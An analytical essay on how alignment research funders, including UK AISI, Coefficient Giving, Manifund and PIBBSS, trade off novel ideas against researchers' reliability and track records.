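# Balancing novelty against reliability when funding and judging alignment research

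## What funders and reviewers of alignment research have to decide

Anyone who funds AI alignment research will eventually get an application from someone with one striking idea, several earlier ideas that came to nothing, and no publications that would impress a stranger. The funder has to weigh the promise of the idea against the poor track record, and must accept or reject the application before anyone can know which was the better guide. Economists and sociologists have studied this choice for decades in other sciences, but alignment is a much younger field, with fewer finished projects to learn from.

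The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines the field as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and to keep those systems under human supervision and control. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so researchers often cannot test a proposal on the systems that matter most.

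Four terms recur in arguments about the choice. Novelty is how far a piece of work departs from what came before; studies of publication records usually measure it by unusual combinations of cited sources. Reliability is how likely a person's or a paper's claims are to hold up when someone checks them. A track record is the known history of a person's results, including wrong and unfinished ones. Because it covers only what is known, a researcher who writes up failures in public will look worse than one who quietly drops them. An idea generator is a researcher who contributes mainly by proposing new hypotheses or approaches, rather than by testing them.

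Novelty and reliability are separate properties, though people often talk as if more of one meant less of the other. Research on fooling image classifiers shows the difference. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. The finding surprised most of the field, and other laboratories reproduced it easily, so it was both novel and reliable. The same paper offered a novel explanation that fared badly, which was that such pictures might be very rare but lie close to almost every ordinary picture. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a simpler property, the networks' nearly linear response to input, was enough to produce the effect.

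Many proposed defences followed, and by 2018 a paper offering one more was conventional. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked nine of the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. The papers whose defences broke were conventional and unreliable. The remaining combination is conventional and reliable work, such as running known attacks against each new model and reporting how many succeed, which is not new but is nearly always right. A reviewer who judged Szegedy's paper by its explanation alone would have marked down a finding that started a line of research. Defenders of idea generators worry about roughly this mistake.

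### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can pay for poor research or turn away an idea that would have worked. The first mistake is easy to see, because the grant is on record, the final report is thin, and the grantmaker has to explain the decision to whoever supplied the money. Poor research can also damage the reputation of the approach it tested. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed people who make such grants, and its *Grantmaking for AI safety* mentions some who regret funding low-quality research that discredited a promising approach.

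When funders reject a good idea, they usually can't find out what they lost, because the applicant takes another job and the project never starts. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and had other offers. She thought the organisation they founded would probably not exist if the money had come later, and no outsider would have known what was lost. Funders learn that they rejected a good idea only when another funder backs it and it succeeds.

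A project that later succeeds may show little sign of promise when it seeks funding. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive on a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Refusing the grant would have seemed like ordinary prudence in 2019, and it would still seem so today.

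It is hard to say how many good ideas go unfunded, and the people best placed to know disagree. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared the bar get rejected or sit in a queue because too few staff had time to assess them. Hazell was writing to recruit grantmakers, so this account calls for some caution. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the same organisation, agreed that limited staff time had held back its giving. But when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent, shovel-ready grants turned up. This is evidence against a large hidden stock of good projects, although "shovel-ready" excludes applicants who have a raw idea but no finished plan.

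### Who judges alignment work, and by what

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grantmakers ask how much good a project would do if carried out well, and how well the applicants would carry it out. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculation than their colleagues in other causes. They use personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar past grants, and they check an applicant's account with former colleagues and neutral experts. The forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists similar questions about applicants: how competent they are, what their references look like, and how strongly past collaborators endorse them. Applicants without collaborators or a reputation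 have little evidence to offer on any of these questions.

A grantmaker who wants to fund a project must then convince a superior. Hazell points out that a grant may seem obviously worthwhile to someone who has spent months in a sub-field but not to the executive who approves it. This favours legible work, whose value an outsider can judge from visible signs such as papers, benchmarks or credentials.

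Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with a budget of roughly $40 million, made it harder to get funding for entirely new research agendas even though the funder thought they might prove necessary. Applicants needed only a 300-word expression of interest to start, and grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. The funder listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was biased toward subjects its own evaluators knew. One area was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new agendas for controlling systems far more capable than people. The funder wrote that the approaches then under discussion might all be insufficient for that task. Yet it set a high bar for moonshots, as it did for conceptual work on AI risk, and advised applicants who had a choice to pick another area. The high bar is defensible if most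 moonshot proposals are bad, but it may exclude good ones if evaluators cannot tell which those are.

Government money passes through a more formal process. AISI's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, with £27 million in the fund, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team is likely to deliver. For innovation, AISI wants originality that goes beyond incremental improvement. For the team, it wants expertise, experience and a track record, and the first-stage form has a space for the applicants'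 five most relevant past outputs. An applicant with one striking idea and little track record would do well on innovation and badly on the team criterion. AISI published no weights for the five criteria, so the assessors have to decide how much each one counts.

The AISI figures also show how large the less visible error, rejecting good proposals, could be. If only one in twenty of the 740 or so unfunded proposals deserved money, the programme missed about 37 good projects while funding 60. AISI may not get an early chance to find them. The February announcement included a second round, but a later notice on AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

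A regrantor is a person to whom a funder gives a budget to grant at their own discretion, without a panel. The main example in alignment is Manifund, a funding platform that chooses "experts in the field of AI safety" and gives each at least $100,000 to hand out, typically in sums of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). Its 2025 group included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each. Regrantors rely on what they happen to know about a person or sub-field. Manifund looks for regrantors with taste, access to promising projects and hustle (*Who we'd like as regrantors*, 2026). It publishes their grants and reasons so that they build up track records, so the track record expected is the regrantor's rather than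 the applicant's.

Machine-learning conferences judge finished papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked its reviewers to rate quality, clarity, significance and originality. Authors' names are usually removed, so in principle a weak track record should not hurt an author. An idea without results has little chance of acceptance, however, and reviewers seldom rerun experiments, as the fate of the 2018 defences suggests.

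Alignment researchers also publish on forums, chiefly LessWrong and its offshoot the Alignment Forum, where posts don't need a referee's approval. Readers vote on posts, and established users' votes count for more. On LessWrong comments, readers vote separately on whether a comment is worthwhile and whether they agree with it, so they can reward an interesting claim while marking it as probably wrong. LessWrong also holds a yearly review of posts that are at least a year old. Some people use forum writing to judge who should get funding. In an older Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one commenter observed that most recent recipients of independent research grants had almost no online presence, while the people they most wanted to fund left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong. The commenter acknowledged that this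 was partly because they lacked private information that the fund's managers had.

### How much money is at stake

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' count. Coefficient Giving alone gave the field over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organisation's 2025 giving to all causes at just over $1 billion. The AI safety totals also cover policy, security and training programmes, so they overstate what alignment researchers receive.

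Single grants have grown too. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award to Resolution, a theory-led alignment nonprofit formerly named Sequent that wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. The award is about thirty times the total Manifund's regrantors have ever given out, and it was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to seek other large donors once it has demonstrated success with "semiautomated alignment theory and empirics", so Coefficient Giving made a very large bet on an unproved method. It hedged by setting the base at $108 million and making the other $52 million depend on hiring success and on how much computing power the work needs.

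The owners of AI companies may later give much larger sums. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The company will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but its own safety research will stay inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and has a programme for reducing AI risks.

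Estimates of the yearly flow vary widely. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe arrived at around $40 billion a year for all causes. In a public discussion published in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, found this a reasonable order of magnitude, based on roughly $400 billion in assets spent at 10% a year. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy donors have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, which would be $4–6 billion on the same assets. He also thought the $40 billion estimate could be far too low if donors who expect AI to transform the world soon decide to spend before it does.

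Even the low figure would strain the people who have to choose. Hazell roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $17–33 million. When assessors are short of time, a proposal that is easy to understand has an advantage unrelated to its merit, because it is quicker to check. More money makes failed projects easier to afford, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to understand an unusual applicant.

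People hold three views on how funders should treat that applicant. Some would fund people for their best ideas and overlook their failures, an approach close to what philanthropists call hits-based giving. Others would require reliability first, and a third group would fund a deliberate mixture. They disagree on five questions: whether novel work is riskier and slower to win recognition; whether peer reviewers score it lower; whether other selection rules, such as lotteries or a "golden ticket" that lets one enthusiastic reviewer secure funding for a proposal, identify good work that panels miss; what a weak track record predicts; and whether alignment depends on the field's best results or its worst.

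## The case for backing people by their best ideas

Suppose that good new ideas are rare, that judging an idea is much easier than having one, and that a bad idea does little harm because people can drop it once they see that it is bad. A funder should then judge researchers by the best thing they have produced. An application with one striking idea and four failed ones would be strong.

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's blog post *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagines a black box that produces scientific hypotheses at the press of a button. Half are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. Alexander thinks the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, even though people would have to test every hypothesis. The astronomer Arthur Eddington tested relativity in 1919 by measuring how the sun bends starlight, but if he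 hadn't, someone else would have. Alexander therefore thinks science is short of people who come up with such theories, rather than people who can test them.

If half of the box's hypotheses are true, finding one true hypothesis takes two tests on average. At a success rate of 1% it takes a hundred, and at 0.1% a thousand. Alexander guesses that the box would still be the most valuable object in the world at 1%, and he thinks even 0.1% sounds pretty good. But at 0.1% the box is worth using only if a thousand tests cost less than one discovery is worth, so the argument depends on the cost of testing as well as the quality of the ideas.

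Alexander argues that real geniuses produce both brilliant ideas and false ones. Isaac Newton spent much of his time looking for codes in the Bible, and Linus Pauling thought vitamin C cured everything. Lynn Margulis transformed cell biology and also doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Alexander attributes Newton's discoveries and mistakes to the same trait, since a man who could see a real pattern that everyone else had missed was also likely to see patterns that weren't there. Many of Newton's contemporaries regarded gravity as occult nonsense, but physicists took it up and ignored the codes. If Alexander is right, a funder who turns away everyone with embarrassing ideas will turn away some of the people with great ones. His examples can't show how often this happens, though, because he took them from a list of geniuses, and very few people who search the Bible for codes make discoveries like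 Newton's.

Alexander favors judging thinkers by what Alyssa Vance calls "positive selection," in which one good call is enough to rule a thinker in, over negative selection, in which one bad call rules a thinker out. He would rather read someone with one original idea and ninety-nine cringeworthy ones than someone who is never badly wrong but never surprising.

He allows several exceptions. Beginners should read a textbook, and people who don't trust themselves to notice errors should read someone who reliably reports the conventional view. Anyone recommending authors to less able readers should avoid those who are wrong too often. If a thinker has had ninety-nine stupid ideas, a reader should suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth, however good it looks.

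An unreliable thinker's good idea is worth as much as anyone else's, but it takes more checking to confirm. Suppose a reader approves nine in ten good ideas and one in ten bad ones. If half of a thinker's ideas are good, an idea this reader approves has a 90% chance of being good. If only one in a hundred is good, the chance is about 8%, and it would take approval from three such readers, judging independently, to raise it to 88%.

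It is unclear whether Alexander's exceptions cover grants. He distinguishes exploring ideas from promoting the right ones to other people, and a grantmaker does some of both. A grant pays for exploration, but it will also lead newcomers and other funders to take the recipient more seriously.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had already made a similar argument for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest. In 2016 it wrote that it was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failure. It considered a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as a grant of the same size that is certain to prevent 500.

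Open Philanthropy argued, partly from history, that one large enough success could make up for a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries that is commonly credited with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, by one historian's account, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy conceded that survivorship bias might be at work, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success, but replied that it had not drawn the examples from a huge pool.

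It also thought philanthropists were unusually well placed to make such bets. They usually have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. They can therefore fund early, unproven ideas, wait decades for results, and support work that only someone with deep knowledge would recognise as important.

This led the organisation to drop some rules that would be sensible elsewhere. It would not require strong evidence before making a grant, because such evidence usually exists only for ideas that others have already explored and funded. It would not defer to experts, though it would learn what they thought and take it as a bad sign if none of them agreed with its view. Staff were not to avoid a grant merely because the reasons for it were hard to explain in writing. These principles would help an applicant with a strange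 idea and no publications, but they are hard to reconcile with the high bar that the same organisation set for moonshots in its 2025 call for proposals.

The essay compares philanthropy with venture capital, where investors also expect most of their companies to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. This reasoning applies less well to alignment research than to start-ups. A start-up without customers runs out of money and a successful one has a market price, but a research programme on the wrong track can continue for as long as its funders believe in it. Investors also can't lose more than their stake, whereas a misguided research project may do wider damage, though Open Philanthropy did advise funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best.

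Open Philanthropy was more demanding about people than Alexander was. It was willing to see projects fail, but it wanted to rely on the enthusiasm of people who were exceptionally well informed, well connected and thoughtful. A funder who practises hits-based giving should accept projects that will probably fail, but that doesn't mean overlooking an applicant's bad judgement, and Open Philanthropy never suggested it did.

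### Connectors and the PIBBSS grant

In 2024, Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS, who is also a Manifund regrantor, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). The group recruits academics from other fields, such as neuroscience and law, and pays them to spend a few months on AI safety. Kidd explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024).

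He relied on a classification from MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). Iterators run experiments on an established agenda, Amplifiers help research teams grow, and Connectors link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. MATS had interviewed 31 leaders and hiring managers, according to Kidd's later count on the podcast Into AI Safety. Every kind of employer most wanted Iterators or Amplifiers. Connectors came up only under independent research, where they ranked below Iterators. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is fair, because Kidd himself observed that successful Connectors usually build their own organisations, so existing employers have little reason to ask for them.

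Kidd thought that Connectors took years to develop and that MATS was a poor place to do it. Its programme lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, when the ideal was twelve to twenty-four months. It also chose scholars to suit its mentors rather than for their own ideas. PIBBSS supported "blue sky" research, basic research that may well lead nowhere. Kidd thought this could be critical if the mainstream plans failed, for instance if AI systems turned out to be no help in aligning their successors. He still considered MATS's mixture of basic and applied work the better strategy overall, but he backed PIBBSS because other institutions were neglecting its kind of work.

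Kidd cited three highlights of PIBBSS's record: Adam Shai's approach to interpreting AI models, Martín Soto's work in decision theory, and Gabriel Weil's proposal to use tort law to make AI companies liable for harm. PIBBSS had supported about fifty researchers, and Kidd wrote nothing about how the others had done, so he was applying positive selection to an organisation. He also admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, among whom he counted PIBBSS's staff. He had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants. Open Philanthropy's essay allows a funder to rely on a trusted expert like this, but it meant that Kidd, a regrantor keen to support unusual ideas, was mostly choosing whom to trust.

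PIBBSS has grown a good deal since. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to it totalling $1,686,290 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, so Kidd's $25,000 soon became a small part of its funding. Kidd had never thought his donation made much difference. The group now offers two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto, as it announced in *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines*. It still uses the name PIBBSS for its fellowship and counts more than 73 alumni. It ran a cohort in London in summer 2026 and scheduled its first winter cohort, of about twenty people, to start in Cape Town in November.

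It is harder to say whether PIBBSS has produced the new paradigms that Kidd hoped for. Shai's work is the best candidate. He and his colleagues found that a language model's internal activity can contain a geometric map of what the model could infer about the hidden process behind its training data. Shai went on to co-found Simplex, which studies how AI systems represent the world and has a grant from Astera (Ramya Mahalingam, *Understanding intelligence*, 2025). Other alumni took jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, which is a good result for a training programme, but people can get such jobs without having had a new idea. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship quotes a mentor who called some of the fellowship's output "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms. That is respectable work, but hits-based funders hope for rarer successes.

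### Support without a specification

PIBBSS fellows get a mentor and a few months. In the comments on the LessWrong version of MATS's report, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, some critics argued for giving newcomers with no track record much more freedom than that. The main critic was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment for about a decade and later wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*.

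Benson-Tilsen accused the field of streetlighting, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. On this view, researchers study current language models because the work is tractable and gives quick feedback, although it may have little bearing on the hard part of alignment. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a later LessWrong post, assumed that streetlighting had mostly taken over the field. Benson-Tilsen wanted funders to spend a lot more on talented newcomers who would attack the core problem independently, even at the expense of existing research.

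The report had found that funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative new agendas. From this Benson-Tilsen inferred that a young person would struggle to get a year's salary, renewable after a review, to spend three years thinking about alignment from scratch. The pattern would also sustain itself, because newcomers don't apply for support that nobody offers, and funders then see few people who want it. This could explain why Favaloro's team at Coefficient Giving found so few excellent proposals that it had missed. But the theory is hard to refute, since a shortage of applicants counts in its favour. A funder could test it by advertising the stipends and seeing who applied.

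Kidd replied that the report described the existing market and did not say what the market ought to be. He said Benson-Tilsen's proposal sounded much like funding more exploratory PhDs in AI safety, which he was happy to consider as a regrantor. A PhD student can get three to five years of funding and, with a hands-off adviser, a free choice of topic. Benson-Tilsen thought this would suit only people who could ignore everyone around them, including the adviser. In his view, no academic structure aims at the core problems of alignment, so journals, conferences, peer reviewers and professors can't judge whether a new approach to them has succeeded, and funders should tell students so. He also objected that the Vitalik Buterin fellowship for PhD students asked for a technical specification of the proposed research, because a funder who wants a new approach is trying to buy something nobody can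 yet specify.

In response to the broader demand, Kidd said that money might not be enough. Even with far more funding, he was unsure about giving talented newcomers no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years, because they might lack mentors, useful feedback, support from other researchers, or access to the strongest AI models. Another participant accepted that a few people should try the purely philosophical route but had little hope for it, and expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple and get a surprising result.

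Benson-Tilsen and Kidd disagree about what inexperienced people with good ideas need. If Benson-Tilsen is right, they mainly need protection from the field's habits, but if Kidd is right, they need help from people who have those habits.

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), interpretability researcher Dan Braun complained that jobs and grants discourage ambitious research, and praised the people who had tried it and failed. He later explained that the ambitious directions he had in mind did get some funding, but that people who choose them may earn a tenth of what an AI company would pay and get little credit from outsiders. The complaint is more convincing about jobs than about grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the organization had made roughly $40 million of grants in the past year for mathematical work toward stronger safety guarantees, and wanted to make more. That figure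 can't include the $160 million award to Resolution. Braun said he did not know enough to judge whether grantmakers could easily fix the problem. He thought any research field probably has the same bias, since it is very hard to fund projects that lack short-term milestones and often involve people without experience that is easy to assess.

Ambitious alignment work may well be scarce, whatever the cause. Chi Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, observed that much of the AI safety community works on indirect matters such as capability evaluations, policy and demonstrations. They added that this was not necessarily a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

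### What a bad idea costs

The weakest premise in the case for backing people by their best ideas is that bad ideas are easy to discard. This is nearly true of reading, where a poor chapter wastes an hour. But Anna Salamon, who used to make the same argument, objected that some thinkers mislead the people who listen to them. Alexander admitted that he had mainly been thinking of books. People are worse at filtering out bad ideas in person, where charisma has more power, and he wished he had included more warnings.

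Short trials are cheap. PIBBSS put the cost of one more fellow for three months at about $30,000, and of one more affiliate for six months at $50,000. At $30,000 each, the $400 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 would pay for over 13,000 fellows, but there are too few qualified judges to choose them well. A commenter on Braun's post estimated that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and thought the ten or twenty most trustworthy of them should be doing the research themselves. Twenty judges would each have more than 600 proposals to assess. Braun believed that leading interpretability researchers are asked to assess far fewer proposals than they could handle, so funders could probably pay for more evaluation than they do.

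When a project fails, the researchers' time may be a greater loss than the money, since a person who spends three years on a hopeless approach can't spend them on anything else. One commenter on Braun's post thought that work on neural networks' internal mechanisms had been bad for the field overall for this reason, though other researchers dispute that. The loss is smallest when the person would not otherwise have worked on alignment, which is more often true of newcomers than of established researchers, so a failed bet on a newcomer usually loses less.

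Alexander's argument also depends on someone being able to test the black box's ideas. Eddington could check a numerical prediction during an eclipse. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could test nine defences for image classifiers in a single paper because each defence was a program that they could attack. Nobody can yet test a proposal for controlling a superhuman system so directly. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, described in a comment on Kidd's post many theoretical projects that had seemed compelling but "failed to bottom out in something tangibly productive". She blamed the lack of feedback from experiments. Such ideas are hard to discard because nothing shows that they are wrong. In the MATS discussion, someone asked Benson-Tilsen how a theorist would find out whether a theory was right. Benson-Tilsen suggested looking at and thinking about minds, and said introspection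 gave the best available access to one, but the questioner did not trust their own brain to report accurately.

Funders can reduce this cost by paying for the first test along with the idea. PIBBSS pairs its theorists with machine-learning engineers and says this greatly improved Shai's experiments. Ammann wanted PIBBSS to develop immature ideas until they had some initial evidence, after which other funders could judge them. AI coding agents are also reducing the engineering skill that such experiments require, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd. Alexander's argument gets stronger as testing gets cheaper, at least for ideas that researchers can test on today's models.

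Ideas that take longer to test are a harder case. Adam Scholl, commenting on Kidd's post, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, said it would and that Carnot and Shannon had surely learned from the industry of their day. He did not say the same of Darwin, who took about twenty years to publish.

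## The case for requiring reliability first

Alexander's essay is about a reader who can test each idea before using it, but researchers mostly don't work that way. Someone studying whether a language model deceives its users relies on other people's results about training methods, datasets and tests, and would never finish if they rechecked them all. A field therefore needs a shared sense of whose results are safe to build on. People who want reliability first worry that funders weaken this shared sense when they back researchers who are often wrong.

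Small differences in reliability matter a lot when a project depends on many earlier results. Suppose a project needs ten results to be true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, all ten are true about 60% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, that falls to about 11%. Most real projects do better than this, because a team often notices when something it relied on doesn't work. Alignment researchers have less chance to notice, since a false claim that a method will control very capable AI systems may cause no trouble until such systems exist.

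### Who is in good standing

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued for vetting in her 2019 reply to Alexander. She wrote that communities such as physicists can take many conclusions for granted while they work on new ones because they have a rough idea of which thinkers are in good standing, and they treat a claim as established once nearly all of those thinkers agree on it. Ridiculing obviously bad arguments helps them decide who belongs. Alexander had briefly discussed this as "social engineering", a term Salamon thought was dismissive because the practice helps a group produce knowledge.

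Vetting saves a great deal of repeated work. One reader of Alexander's essay spent tens of hours checking some of a single scholar's claims, in an area close to the reader's own specialty. If a hundred colleagues each spent thirty hours on the same check, it would take 3,000 hours in total, while one check that everybody trusted would take thirty. The same reader doubted that false ideas are usually easy to spot. Once people have thrown out the obvious errors, much of what is left may be wrong in subtler ways.

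But good standing is only as useful as the vetting behind it, and peer reviewers missed the flaws in the 2018 image-classifier defences.

Salamon also thought that unreliable thinkers could harm people who only want hypotheses from them. Some lie or manipulate, which can disrupt a listener's thinking for a long time. A listener who plans to ignore the bad arguments has to notice every manipulative tactic alone, whereas a group can pool what its members have seen, so she wanted communities to share information about past dishonesty. A funder could similarly treat a misreported result, but not a failed hypothesis, as a reason to distrust an applicant's next application.

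Salamon was not criticizing honest people with mistaken hypotheses. She thought idea generators were valuable even when unreliable, and she would rule in an honest thinker for a single hypothesis that was correct, important and new. Like Alexander, she would hear out the applicant with one striking idea and several failures. But she would not treat the applicant's conclusions as established, and a funder who accepted her argument could pay for the idea while requiring someone else to test it.

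She later revised part of the comment. In November 2020 she said she would no longer write it, and in August 2021 she rejected the view that a community should caution its adult members against talking to people who reason misleadingly. She thought it should instead give them more information and let them choose, because she didn't trust anyone to decide whom others should avoid talking to. She also gave up the idea that organisations should offer simplified stories to help people feel good about one another's donations. She wrote that her own dislike of criticism had helped prompt the original comment, and that she should have disclosed it like a conflict of interest.

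This last admission is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude people for bad reasoning, since established researchers would judge the reasoning of their own critics. The revision weakens the case for strict funding less, because a funder who turns down an application doesn't stop anyone from reading the applicant's work or talking to them.

### Work that nothing can correct

Researchers become reliable partly by finding out when they are wrong, and some alignment research offers few chances to do so. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann complained about compelling theories that came to nothing, and said that after PIBBSS's first two years she had not been entirely happy with its research output. In her view, it is hard to tell from theory alone where to go next, or whether you are making progress at all. Contact with a real system forces theorists to turn an abstract idea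 into a prediction that could fail, and eventually into something a designer can use.

If Ammann is right, the fact that a theorist's ideas have never failed a test may mean very little, because the theorist may have been right every time or may never have proposed anything a test could refute.

Ammann said she was not arguing against theory. She thought a theoretical project without any contact with reality should look for some, but that funders shouldn't disregard it in the meantime. Her remedy for PIBBSS was to have roughly 10–15% of each cohort do experimental machine learning, and she would have started to worry about the programme's character if the share rose above 20%.

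In his reply about Darwin, Carnot and Shannon, Adam Scholl said he thought that most research that founded a new field had involved evidence from the world, but often in forms that other scientists and engineers of the day would not have recognised. Teixeira largely agreed. He objected only to the idea that, because nobody can yet study a superhuman AI, researchers must do long stretches of philosophy before any experiment.

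A funder who required a solid record would probably have backed two of the three examples, Darwin and Shannon. Darwin had won the Royal Society's Royal Medal for his work on coral reefs and barnacles six years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, and Shannon had won an engineering prize for his master's thesis years before he published his theory of information. Carnot is the counterexample. He published his theory of heat engines in his twenties, it was the only work he published in his lifetime, and engineers took little notice of it for years. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against requiring quick feedback than against requiring past competence, though three famous successes can't show how many people like Carnot a competence requirement would exclude.

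### Written criteria and personal networks

Funders trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may learn the outcome too late to improve their grantmaking. A funder of malaria programmes, by contrast, can look at malaria rates to learn which grants worked, and so which of its instincts to trust.

The director of a Washington advocacy group made this point in 2025, in a long criticism of five AI safety funders that had declined to support the group. The director had spent five years running grant competitions for American homelessness services. Those competitions used a published rubric. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and the organisers published the results.

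The AI safety funders offered nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and strategic judgement, but it weighed them "holistically". Its rejection letter contained no scores, and the director could find no discussion of three of the six considerations. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, an investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The fund approved applications whose average cleared a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time, but it had no written standard for what earned a 3. One of its managers doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles.

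The director had an obvious stake, and the complaint was about policy advocacy rather than alignment research. Rubrics also suit homelessness services better than research, because nobody can count alignment insights the way they count apartments, and applicants would learn to produce whatever earned points. The director would address this by letting grantmakers overrule the score as long as they wrote down why. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, since a funder that records its exceptions can later see which ones succeeded.

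Government funders already do some of this. UK AISI published the criteria for its Alignment Project in advance and helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The grants covered mathematics, learning theory and economics, so the formal procedure did not limit the programme to conventional machine learning.

Without written criteria, "betting on people" can turn into betting on acquaintances. The digest *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, describes closing a call for proposals to make room for identifying a gap in the field and headhunting a founder to fill it. Headhunters can approach only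 people they have heard of. When the post's author listed four colleagues who had joined early in their careers, a reader pointed out that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

Even PIBBSS, which Kidd praised as a home for weird ideas, chose its longer-term affiliates mainly for a proven record of excellent research. Its operations director, Dušan Nešić, wrote in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the group had very few such places and filled them through word-of-mouth recommendations and very limited public rounds.

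Nobody has shown that these funders pass over better applicants they don't know in favour of people they do. But the funders would struggle to find out, because they have no common measure for comparing the two groups. Requiring reliability helps only if strangers can demonstrate it, for instance by publishing code that anyone can run, and not if "reliability" means references from well-known colleagues.

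### When "hits-based" is not a reason

Hits-based giving makes it easier to defend a grant whose merits outsiders can't see. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to an organisation called Helena for policy work on health security, which concerns pandemics rather than AI. A forum post, *Questions about OP grant to Helena*, argued that Helena had no visible record in the subject and that the public description of the grant explained almost nothing. The grant's investigator replied that he had made reference calls, considered similar concerns, and found the case strong enough for a "hits-based bet", especially as the bar for funding was lower at the time.

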